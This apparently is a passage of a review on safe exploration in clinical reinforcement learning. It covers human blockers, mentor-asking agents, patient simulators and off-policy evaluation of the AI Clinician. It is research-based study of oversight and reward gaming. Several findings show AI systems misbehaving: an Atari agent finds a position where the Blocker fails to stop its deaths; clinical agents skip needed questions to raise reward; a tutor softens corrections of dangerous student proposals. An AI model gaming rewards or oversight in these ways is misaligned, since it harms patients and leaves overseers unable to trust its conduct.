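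These results rely on mistakes being reversible in some sense. Some assume that the agent can always get back from a bad state to a good one, or that it restarts after each attempt, as in a video game. Others compare the agent only with what was still achievable after its mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent that has ruined everything looks perfect by that standard, because nothing it does afterwards matters. In a hospital, the agent can start again with each new patient, but that doesn't undo the death of an earlier one.

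The problem also persists over time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in a broad class of environments, an agent guaranteed to become optimal must keep trying everything, and so ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

A safe agent therefore needs information that doesn't come from its own experiments. It might start from a policy that developers already know is safe, as Chen and colleagues' method does. It might also get help from a person while it learns.

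### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The simplest kind of help is a supervisor who stops the agent before it does something terrible. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games, where a catastrophe would hurt no one. They defined catastrophe as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

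Saunders and colleagues had a researcher watch every frame for about the first four and a half hours of an agent's training. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent lost points. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over from the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold low so that it would miss as few dangerous actions as possible, accepting that it would also block some safe ones.

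With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker oversaw them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, agents still died, but the death rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed badly. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level, which earned the agent more points than the harder second level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker did not prevent this, presumably because the position was unlike its training examples. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of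 20.

They also tried giving the agent a large penalty for catastrophes without blocking them. Its catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero, even though the penalty in Pong exceeded any reward the agent could win. The agent kept forgetting to avoid catastrophes. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped choosing these actions completely only when the researchers froze the policy and removed its randomness, so an agent that keeps learning needs a permanent safeguard.

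The amount of human work depends on how rare the dangerous actions are:

hours of oversight = time per decision × decisions per dangerous attempt × dangerous examples needed

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the danger zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year for a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge.

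Suppose a doctor needs one minute to check each dose the sepsis agent proposes, one dose in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier again needs 120 examples of dangerous doses. The doctor would have to check 120,000 doses for about 1,500 patients, which would take 2,000 hours. Real dangers are also more varied than the one in Pong, so 120 examples would probably be too few.

Blocking also works best when a disaster can be avoided at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes of this kind, so their supervisor needed no skill at the games. A supervisor could block a tenfold overdose of norepinephrine in this way, but if a patient's lungs fill with fluid over a day, there may have been no single dose that looked wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020) warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a supervisor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions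 even if they would never have chosen it.

Later work has automated more of the supervision, though imperfectly. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a learned recovery policy takes over when a simulated robot is in danger. This reduced falls by a factor of 2 to 21 on three robots, counting the falls needed to train the recovery policy, but didn't eliminate them. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when and how to intervene on real robots, and keeps a human ready to take over.

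### Agents that hand decisions to a mentor

A supervisor who watches every decision an agent makes spends most of the time on safe ones. An agent that asks for help only when it needs it could save that time, and several researchers have proved that this works under certain conditions.

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an adviser, then observe what the adviser does and what happens. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves, and drops those that become too improbable. It acts alone only if the adviser might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best action in every state.

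Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret then approaches zero as its planning horizon grows. The number of decisions it hands over to its adviser grows as the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 16 times as long requires only about twice as many handovers. The adviser needs to choose the best action only occasionally, so the agent can outperform it. The agent may still discard the true hypothesis through bad luck, so it is unlikely to fall into a trap but still could.

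In the example of the two patients, these assumptions require the adviser to sometimes give the new dose to the patient it would cure and never to the one it would kill, so the adviser must already be able to tell them apart. The agent learns what the adviser knows, and neither of them discovers the cure. Kosoy also assumes a finite number of states, which the agent can encounter repeatedly, so the theorem doesn't have to define what makes two cases similar. But no two real patients are ever in exactly the same state.

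Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list of possible worlds, each of which may depend on the whole history. Their agent ranks the worlds by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable to cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of those worlds. It tends to ask its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this cautious policy, and always asks when every action it could take might lead to the worst possible result.

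Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to compute,

Pr(the agent never causes the event first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the agent's initial belief in an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Because the two worlds look the same until then, the agent can't rule out the imaginary one before the event. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this world, so causing the event looks as bad as possible, even if nobody described the event in advance.

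The agent may need to be extremely cautious. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 provides no guarantee, and a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, because the agent then starts with a stronger belief in the correct model of the world.

Cohen and Hutter assume almost nothing about the mentor's skill, but their theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing the event. Once the mentor has caused it, the agent has a precedent and the protection ends. In a hospital, one accidental overdose by a doctor could be enough. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking approaches zero, but the theorem gives no rate. The agent's list of possible worlds must also include the real one, and the calculations are intractable for any realistic list. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a similar safety result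 and bounds regret relative to the best of several mentors, but leaves a computable version to future work.

### How many questions an agent must ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures success by the chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe. This is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, so small risks accumulate, as they do when a shield allows a slightly risky action at every step.

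They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of decisions on which it asks for help falls towards zero, even if its mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the range of one measurement into many narrow bands, where the right action in one band is unrelated to the right action in the next. An agent that asks few questions has to guess in most bands, and the small risks from each guess add up.

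Two assumptions rule this out. The mentor's policy must belong to a family of rules simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar cases. Suppose the mentor recommended a dose for an earlier patient. If the agent gives that dose to a new patient, the risk of catastrophe may differ from the risk under the mentor's own choice for the new patient by at most

L × distance between the two patients

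where L is a fixed number. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices. Before giving a dose, it looks for the most similar patient for whom the mentor recommended that dose, and asks for help if even that patient is too different. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep improving its predictions.

Under these assumptions, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of decisions T grows. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to ordinary rewards in environments with irreversible mistakes. They also bound the number of questions, which grows as

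T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a case. Leaving out constants, an agent making a million decisions would ask about 3% of the time if n were 1, and about 10% if n were 2. With the 38 features of the sepsis agent, it would ask about 84% of the time. Halving that share would take about 3 × 10²³ times as many decisions. This is an upper bound, so a real agent might need less help, but nobody has proved that it would. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past cases could greatly reduce the number of questions.

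The mentor's safety also limits the agent's. Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding any application that lacks a mentor who is almost always safe. Bad advice may be worse than none. In simulations from *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), a mistaken expert gave the agent no benefit in the worst case, and a hostile one could increase the agent's regret by convincing it that it was in a different environment.

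### A treatment tool that asks when its estimates disagree

Practical systems replace these theoretical tests with a simpler measure of uncertainty. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built a tool that starts with a policy trained on past data and keeps learning as it recommends treatments. Five neural networks each estimate the long-term value of every treatment, and the tool chooses the one with the highest average. It also calculates how much the five estimates vary:

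variation = standard deviation of the five estimates / size of their average

The tool marks a case for expert review if this figure exceeds about 0.2 for any treatment. For example, estimates of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 give 0.32, which triggers a review, while estimates of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 give only 0.07. A separate set of fixed rules checks vital signs and forbidden drug combinations before any treatment goes ahead.

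Qin and colleagues tested the tool on synthetic patients with ten features and five possible treatments, using a digital twin, a model that predicts how a patient's condition will change. A program acted as the expert. Partway through, the simulated patients became about 20 years older. The tool queried the expert on 13.05% of steps, versus 15.48% for DQN, a standard RL method with a single value network. The tool ended with 1,620 labelled cases and DQN with 920, which is odd if the tool asked less often about the same stream of patients.

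Every method had a safety score of 1.0, but the score measured only whether recommendations passed the fixed rules, so the experiment can't show that asking experts made patients safer. The overall query rate also doesn't show whether the tool asked experts more often when the older patients arrived.

The timing of help matters too. In the theories of Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues, the agent gets help before it acts. Qin and colleagues instead collect uncertain cases until there are enough to send the expert a varied batch. The answers improve the policy but may come too late for the patient whose case prompted the question.

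A weakness of the formula is that the threshold's effect depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding 100 to every estimate in the second example would leave the choice of treatment unchanged, but the variation would fall from 0.32 to 0.03 and the tool would no longer send a query.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) sets a more meaningful target by limiting how often the agent acts alone when help would have been useful. If help would have improved 200 decisions and the limit is 5%, the agent may make up to ten of them without help. But all misses count equally, so those ten could include the most dangerous ones. The agent also finds out whether help was useful only when it asks for it.

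### When the agent is confidently wrong

Every method of this kind relies on the agent to recognise when it needs help. Saunders and colleagues wrote that an algorithm deciding when to call a human "must have no false negatives", and no measure of uncertainty comes close to that standard.

Five networks trained on the same records can share a mistake, just as raters can. Suppose some patients take a medicine at home that makes a certain dose dangerous, and the hospital's records don't mention it. All five networks learn the dose's average effect across patients who do and don't take the medicine. With enough data, their estimates agree closely, so the tool doesn't request human input.

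The theorems exclude this situation by assumption. Kosoy assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, as do Cohen and Hutter. Plaut and colleagues assume an exact measure of how similar two cases are. They give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that simply compares sizes will wrongly treat the larger spot as familiar. They call perfect detection of unfamiliar cases a major open problem.

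An unnoticed error can also affect later decisions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how software agents build each step on assumptions from earlier ones, and how an irreversible step limits later corrections. A dosing agent that misjudges a patient in the first hour may give several litres of fluid before its estimates become inconsistent.

Some safeguards work even when the agent is wrongly confident. A shield can enforce a maximum dose, and experts can review a random sample of the decisions on which the agent did not ask for help. If they check 3,000 and find none dangerous, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of dangerous decisions, provided that the experts judge correctly and future cases are similar. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, but it is weak because each patient faces that risk at every hourly decision.

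### How clinical trials justify the same risk

Doctors also have to find out what untried treatments do, and the argument about the two patients applies equally to them. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient receives, and some may die who would have survived on the other one. Research ethics rules allow this risk under certain conditions, which would be hard for an exploring agent to meet.

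One condition is equipoise, meaning that the expert community is uncertain which treatment is better. Doctors then don't knowingly give any patient inferior care. Equipoise applies to specific treatments for specific groups of patients, and a trial's protocol defines both in advance. But an agent that explores freely may try a dose simply because it has little data on it, even if no doctor would defend that dose.

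Patients, or people acting for them, must also normally consent. Many sepsis patients are too ill to decide, so relatives may decide for them, and some countries allow emergency research without prior consent under strict safeguards. A researcher can explain two fixed treatments, but it is harder to explain what a person is consenting to with a learning agent, because the agent's policy may have changed by the next morning.

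Trials also have stopping rules. An independent committee examines the results at planned points and can end the trial if one treatment is clearly worse. The committee needs stricter statistical thresholds for these early looks, because five looks at the usual 5% level would produce a false alarm about 14% of the time. Such rules work for a trial that compares a few treatments, but the 750-state sepsis model has 18,750 combinations of state and dose. If 1% of them were reliably lethal, and a committee banned each of those after a single death, testing every combination would kill about 188 patients.

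A hospital could meet the equipoise condition by letting the agent experiment only with doses that doctors already consider reasonable for that patient. For example, the sepsis guidelines leave the amount of later fluid open, so an agent could randomise between giving more and giving less, with consent and a stopping rule. This resembles Kosoy's rule that the agent may take only actions the adviser might take. The agent could learn which accepted dose works better, but it could never find the cure in the example of the two patients. Testing that dose would require a separate trial and prior evidence that it might help.

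## Is practising on simulated patients a safe substitute?

An agent can give simulated patients lethal doses thousands of times without harming anyone. But it learns how the simulator responds, so any guarantee about its policy applies to the simulator rather than to real patients. In the example of the two patients with identical measurements, a simulator could not show which one the untried dose would cure unless its designers already knew.

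### What a patient simulator contains

A diabetes simulator is a set of equations. In *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019) published a simulator whose eight differential equations describe how injected insulin reaches the blood, how it acts on glucose, and how the body absorbs carbohydrate. They created 100 virtual patients by varying body weight and insulin sensitivity (how strongly a person responds to insulin), and 99 of them met the criteria for plausible behaviour, such as glucose settling above 300 mg/dL without insulin.

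The best-known simulator, UVA/Padova, comes from the universities of Virginia and Padua and has 300 virtual patients. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin controllers. The RL agent in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) receives the time of day and a virtual patient's glucose, insulin rate and recent carbohydrates, and sets the background insulin rate. *Diabetes Technology*, a review, reports that a day of treatment takes under two seconds to simulate. It recommends simulators for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs, but warns that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people.

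For an agent that talks to patients, a simulated patient is a hidden set of facts plus a rule-based program or language model that reveals them when the agent asks. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), language models reproduced the clinical content of patient conversations fairly well but expressed more negative emotion than human actors in the same role. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users, based on real conversations, for testing chatbots that judge how urgently people in Kenya, South Africa and India need care. Real conversations were longer and more varied than the simulated ones, so this testing reduced but did not eliminate the failures that reached real users.

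### Errors an agent can learn from its simulator

The 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator underestimated how often glucose falls too low, so a policy could have met a limit on low glucose in simulation and broken it in real patients. Resalat and colleagues report that the 2013 version overcorrected and overestimated how often glucose falls too low. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, neither version modelled how insulin sensitivity changes during the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner.

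Simulators can also be least accurate when patients are in most danger. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) tests new software by replaying real patients' sensor data and calculating what different doses would have done. The calculation assumes a linear response to insulin. If the new doses differ greatly from the old ones, the calculation can't reliably predict how the body releases its own glucose during severe low blood sugar.

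A guarantee may not carry over from one virtual patient to another. Kwon and colleagues set two targets: more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on an index of glucose risk. On the virtual patients used for training, seven of their eight algorithms met both targets on average. On other virtual patients, none of the eight met either target. The two groups differed only in the numbers fed into the simulator's equations, whereas a real patient may not fit those equations at all.

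Results from simulators can sound like clinical findings. In *Closed-Loop digital therapeutics empowered by deep reinforcement learning and wearable sensing*, Dong, Chen and Peng (2026) report that their agent for planning exercise after knee surgery caused 40% fewer re-injuries than an aggressive exercise plan. All of these injuries were simulated, so the figure depends on how the simulator models injury from exercise.

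### An agent that pays for each question

An agent can learn dangerous behaviour even from a perfect simulator. Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, using three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent decides whether to approve, change, refuse or escalate a request for more medication. In the second, it decides how urgently to treat a patient with chest or abdominal pain. In the third, it chooses no dose, a reduced dose or a full dose of a blood thinner, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

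Each patient has a hidden state, such as the severity of the illness. At each turn, the agent either asks about one finding, such as low blood pressure, or commits to an action, which ends the case. Its score is

R = U(state, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

where U is a table of values that Murphy and Saenz set by hand. Since they know every probability in the simulator, they can calculate the best possible policy exactly. Before each question, this policy works out how the possible answers would change the choice of action, and it stops when no question is worth its price. In the diagnosis task it asks 3.9 questions on average.

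The agent was MedGemma, a medical language model with four billion parameters. It attempted each training case eight times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Murphy and Saenz compared two ways of scoring an attempt. **Outcome-only training** uses R, so a lucky guess after one question scores better than the same action after a careful work-up. **Process credit** adds a bonus for questions that reduce uncertainty about the hidden state:

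training reward = R + λ × Σ (H before the answer − H after the answer)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the state is certain, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose two states are equally likely and an answer makes one of them 90% likely. H falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and with λ = 0.2 the bonus is about 0.07, more than twice the penalty for asking the question. The bonus applies only during training, and all the results below use R.

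### Higher average reward, worse emergencies

Murphy and Saenz tested the diagnosis agents on 60 new cases, including two emergencies. The figures for outcome-only training and process credit are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, emergencies | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
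| Process credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Separate questioning phase, best version | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Separate questioning phase, final version | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward by 0.034. Asking 0.7 fewer questions per case accounts for more than half of that gain, because each question lowers the reward. Results on emergencies got worse, but this lowered the average by only 0.002 because just two of the 60 cases were emergencies. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best policy asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and scores 0.83. In half of its 12 attempts at this case, an outcome-only agent asked one question, admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment and scored 0.17.

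Process credit brought the reward on emergencies back to about where it had been before training, but no higher. The clearest improvement was on the 35 cases of moderate severity. Murphy and Saenz counted a case as solved if at least one of 12 attempts scored within 0.03 of the best policy. By this measure, the agent solved 38% of moderate cases after outcome-only training and 67% with process credit. This test is generous because an agent that succeeds on only 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. With process credit, the agent still asked about half as many questions as the best policy.

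The needless questions came from a third method, which trains the agent to gather information in one phase and choose an action in another. At its best, this agent solved both emergencies. But it kept questioning patients who had nothing seriously wrong, and the share of those cases it solved fell from 48% to 4%. With further training, it lost its advantage on emergencies and asked even more questions.

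### When process credit is too weak, too strong or no help

In the blood-thinner task, the best policy asks about 2.8 questions. An agent trained only on outcomes asked 1.4, one trained with λ = 0.1 asked 2.7, and one trained with λ = 0.2 asked 4.1. Setting λ to 0.1 works because a useful answer in this task lowers H by about 0.33, which earns a bonus of 0.033, slightly more than the 0.03 penalty for asking. Calculating that bonus requires exact probabilities for every finding, which are available in a simulator but not in a hospital.

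A developer who looked only at average reward would have picked the wrong agent. The agent that asked 1.4 questions had an average reward of −0.012, while the one that asked 2.7 averaged −0.036. The agent that asked fewer questions also scored well on patients at high risk of clots, but only because it treated aggressively without checking for other risks. Aggressive treatment suits those patients but can harm people who bleed easily.

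Entropy is also an imperfect measure of a question's value. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a patient is not an emergency, and a worrying answer lowers this to 60%. The answer may save the patient's life, but H rises from 0.20 to 0.67, so with λ = 0.2 the agent loses about 0.09 unless later answers make it more certain again. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead rewarding questions for improving the decision.

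In the medication task, the agent first learned by imitating 800 example dialogues. After this training, it asked 2.8 questions per case and averaged 0.195 on high-risk patients. Outcome-only training raised its overall average from 0.318 to 0.431, but cut its questions to 1.3 per case and its high-risk average to 0.032. Process credit barely helped, with a high-risk average of 0.043.

Gaps in the demonstrations were hard to repair too. When Murphy and Saenz removed all the emergencies from the diagnosis examples, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so RL had no successful attempt to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the emergencies, the agent solved each of the 14 emergencies in a larger test at least once in 12 attempts, although its typical attempt was poor. RL with process credit improved the typical attempt, but the number of emergencies solved fell from 14 to two.

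These experiments show that outcome-only training can teach an agent to skip necessary questions, but they don't show how often this happens. They used one small model, and only the main diagnosis comparison had more than one training run. That test included only two emergencies, so the high-risk figures are only illustrative. Murphy and Saenz also used the test cases to pick the best version of the two-phase agent, which inflates its results. No clinical experts checked the values in U, and a smaller penalty for each question or a larger one for missed emergencies might have produced a more careful agent. The simulated patients also answer every question correctly, with a plain yes or no.

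### A tutor that was too polite to correct mistakes

The same problem can arise when the score comes from a judge instead of a formula. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to guide groups of medical students through a case by asking questions. Simulated students took part in the training dialogues, and another language model judged the tutor's replies. When an early version of the reward emphasised reaching the right diagnosis, the tutor told the students the answer. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided a correction after a student proposed something dangerous.

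He and colleagues responded with a veto. If the judge marks a reply negatively for factual accuracy, safety or required format, the whole reply gets a reward of −15 regardless of its other marks, so a pleasant tone can't make up for dangerous content. The veto applied to between 8% and 12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later.

That decline could mean that the tutor learned to be safe or learned which dangers the judge misses. Other evidence at least partly supports the first explanation. Three medical educators rated the finished tutor 8.57 out of 10 for professionalism and safety. In automated tests on one set of cases, the finished tutor scored 8.26 for safety, and a version trained without the veto scored 6.92. Their scores for teaching strategy were almost identical.

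The veto penalises dangerous replies but doesn't rule them out. He and colleagues also planted unsafe or unethical proposals among the simulated students. In about one case in nine, the student did not acknowledge and correct the error on the next turn.

### Evidence that connects simulated and real patients

There is more reason to trust a simulator if it correctly predicts what happens to real patients under a treatment that its designers did not use to build it. Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010) ran this test in *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, using records from a randomised trial in intensive care. Staff aimed to keep glucose between about 80 and 110 mg/dL in one group and between 140 and 180 in the other.

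Chase and colleagues estimated each patient's insulin sensitivity hour by hour from the records, which gave them a virtual copy of the patient. They then treated the second group's copies under the first group's rules and compared the results with the first group's real results, and did the same in reverse. The simulated results were within 1% to 10% of the real ones.

This evidence supports using the simulator to compare similar sets of rules for similar patients. It covers 211 of the 350 patients in the original data, because Chase and colleagues left out those who had received no insulin or had too few measurements. It also doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for doses that neither group received. An RL agent may well choose such doses, just as it can move towards cases where a cost model underestimates harm.

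Accurate forecasts also don't show that a simulated patient is a safe substitute for a real one. In many records, patients take more insulin when they eat more, so a model can forecast glucose well without separating the effect of the insulin from that of the meal. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* tests whether digital twins fitted to individual patients respond plausibly to changes in insulin or carbohydrate. It also describes a six-month randomised trial in which using such twins to adjust insulin-pump settings increased the time patients' glucose stayed in the target range. The trial is much stronger evidence than a good forecast, but it applies only to those twins, used in that way.

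The most direct check is to run the same controller on real and simulated patients. Resalat and colleagues did this with 20 people with type 1 diabetes and 20 virtual patients matched by weight and daily insulin. Both groups had the same meals over three and a half days. Glucose was in range 78.1% of the time for the virtual patients and 74.3% for the real ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but with groups this small, the simulator could still plausibly be overstating time in range by as much as 8 percentage points.

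A comparison this small can reveal little about rare harms, as the 3/n rule implies. If a controller causes a seizure in one patient in 1,000, there is only a 2% chance of a seizure occurring in a group of 20, so the simulator could be badly wrong about seizures and still match everything the researchers observed.

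## Can past patient records replace experiments on patients?

Hospitals already hold records of patients who received many different treatments. In offline RL, an agent learns from these records without treating anyone. The records are a form of human demonstration, because a doctor chose each dose. The agent also uses what happened to each patient afterwards to try to work out which decisions helped, so it does more than imitate the doctors.

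In principle, this could produce a better policy than any the doctors followed. But the agent must estimate what would have happened to patients under doses they didn't receive, which the records don't contain.

### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

The best-known example is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed it from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They built it as follows:

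1. They described each patient with 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses, in four-hour blocks covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar cases, and each group became a state.
3. They used the same kind of dose grid as Sun and Tang's agent, with 25 possible actions.
4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to every other state and converted the counts into probabilities.
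5. They set the reward at +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died, and calculated the policy with the highest expected return.

The researchers excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times, so the agent could choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. They then built 500 versions of the agent from different samples of the data, picked the best and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

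The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In the test data, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the AI Clinician's policy. The policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

Ignoring the discount on later rewards, two points on this scale equal one percentage point of survival, so the gap is about 14 percentage points. Only 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital, so if the estimate were right, the AI Clinician would have prevented more than four-fifths of those deaths. Yet Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Their calculation therefore needs close examination.

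### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed from data produced by another policy. The AI Clinician's score came from a common method called weighted importance sampling, which relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Each patient gets a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

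Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors chose it, and T is the number of decisions. If G is a patient's return, then

estimated value of the new policy = Σ(w × G) / Σw

A patient counts for more if they received a treatment that the new policy favours but doctors rarely gave, because that patient stands in for many similar patients who didn't receive it.

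Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and the doctors chose that dose half the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches the policy at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 17 out of 17,000 records will match. Each match has a weight of 1,024 and all other records have a weight of zero, so the estimate depends entirely on 17 patients. If two of them died, estimated mortality would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5% to 36%. Even if all 17 survived, the upper limit would be about 16%.

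Shorter steps make this worse because fewer records match the policy at every step. A policy that agrees with doctors 90% of the time would match about 2,550 of 17,000 records over 18 four-hour steps, but only about nine over 72 one-hour steps. The hourly decisions that Sun and Tang found useful for training are therefore much harder to evaluate.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the AI Clinician takes its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions otherwise. This keeps every patient in the calculation but gives some almost no weight. If doctors chose two actions equally often and the AI Clinician recommends one of them, receiving the other just once leaves a patient with about 1/2,400 of the weight of a patient who received the recommended action.

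The effective sample size is the number of patients who effectively contribute to an estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that for one sepsis policy, a group of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. Researchers still use the method. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model evaluated this way on 6,928 patients, with a confidence interval based on 10,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws from the same data). Redrawing shows how much the estimate varies but doesn't add patients to the data.

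Picking the best of many versions can also inflate the result. Komorowski and colleagues compared 500 versions and chose the one with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too high, about 25 of them will be, and the highest bound is more likely to be one of these. Testing the chosen version on data from other hospitals guards against this error, but not against errors common to both datasets.

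### Why giving no drugs scored better than the doctors

Komorowski and colleagues also scored a policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors, for comparison. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Withholding both treatments from everyone with sepsis would kill many people, so Jeter and colleagues suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

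Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method judges the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. In theory, the weights correct for this by counting severely ill untreated patients more heavily, but doctors almost never leave such patients untreated, so hardly any such records exist.

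The reply explains the strange result, but it also confirms that the method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues argue that the same bias did not help the AI Clinician, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That makes a bias towards untreated patients unlikely, but the AI Clinician's score still depends on the patients who happened to receive the doses it recommends, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

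Jeter and colleagues also argued that an agent could raise its score by disagreeing with doctors about patients who were likely to die, since those deaths would then hardly count. The AI Clinician could not have learned this during training, which used the transition probabilities rather than importance sampling. But choosing the highest-scoring of 500 versions could favour one that did this by chance.

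Another criticism concerned the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure might collapse and a doctor might restore it with a vasopressor. The average pressure for the block could then look normal, and the agent might learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

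Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician, using hourly data on 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. This is weak evidence about the original AI Clinician, because the patients and the model were different and one case can't establish a general pattern.

Komorowski and colleagues defended the transition probabilities with a simulation. When their model followed the doctors' policy, it predicted mortality of 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the results of the doctors' policy, but not that it can predict the results of a different one. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, at most 5% had, so the evidence for those recommendations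 may be limited.

Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly and needed prospective testing. (Later sections cover how clinicians reacted to its advice and the safety case that researchers built for it.)

### When sicker patients get more of a drug

A more basic problem would remain even if every record matched the new policy. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often, so a drug that saves lives can look deadly. Here is an invented example with 2,000 patients:

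| Patients | Received the drug | Deaths | Did not receive it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| Severe illness | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 328 (32.8%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

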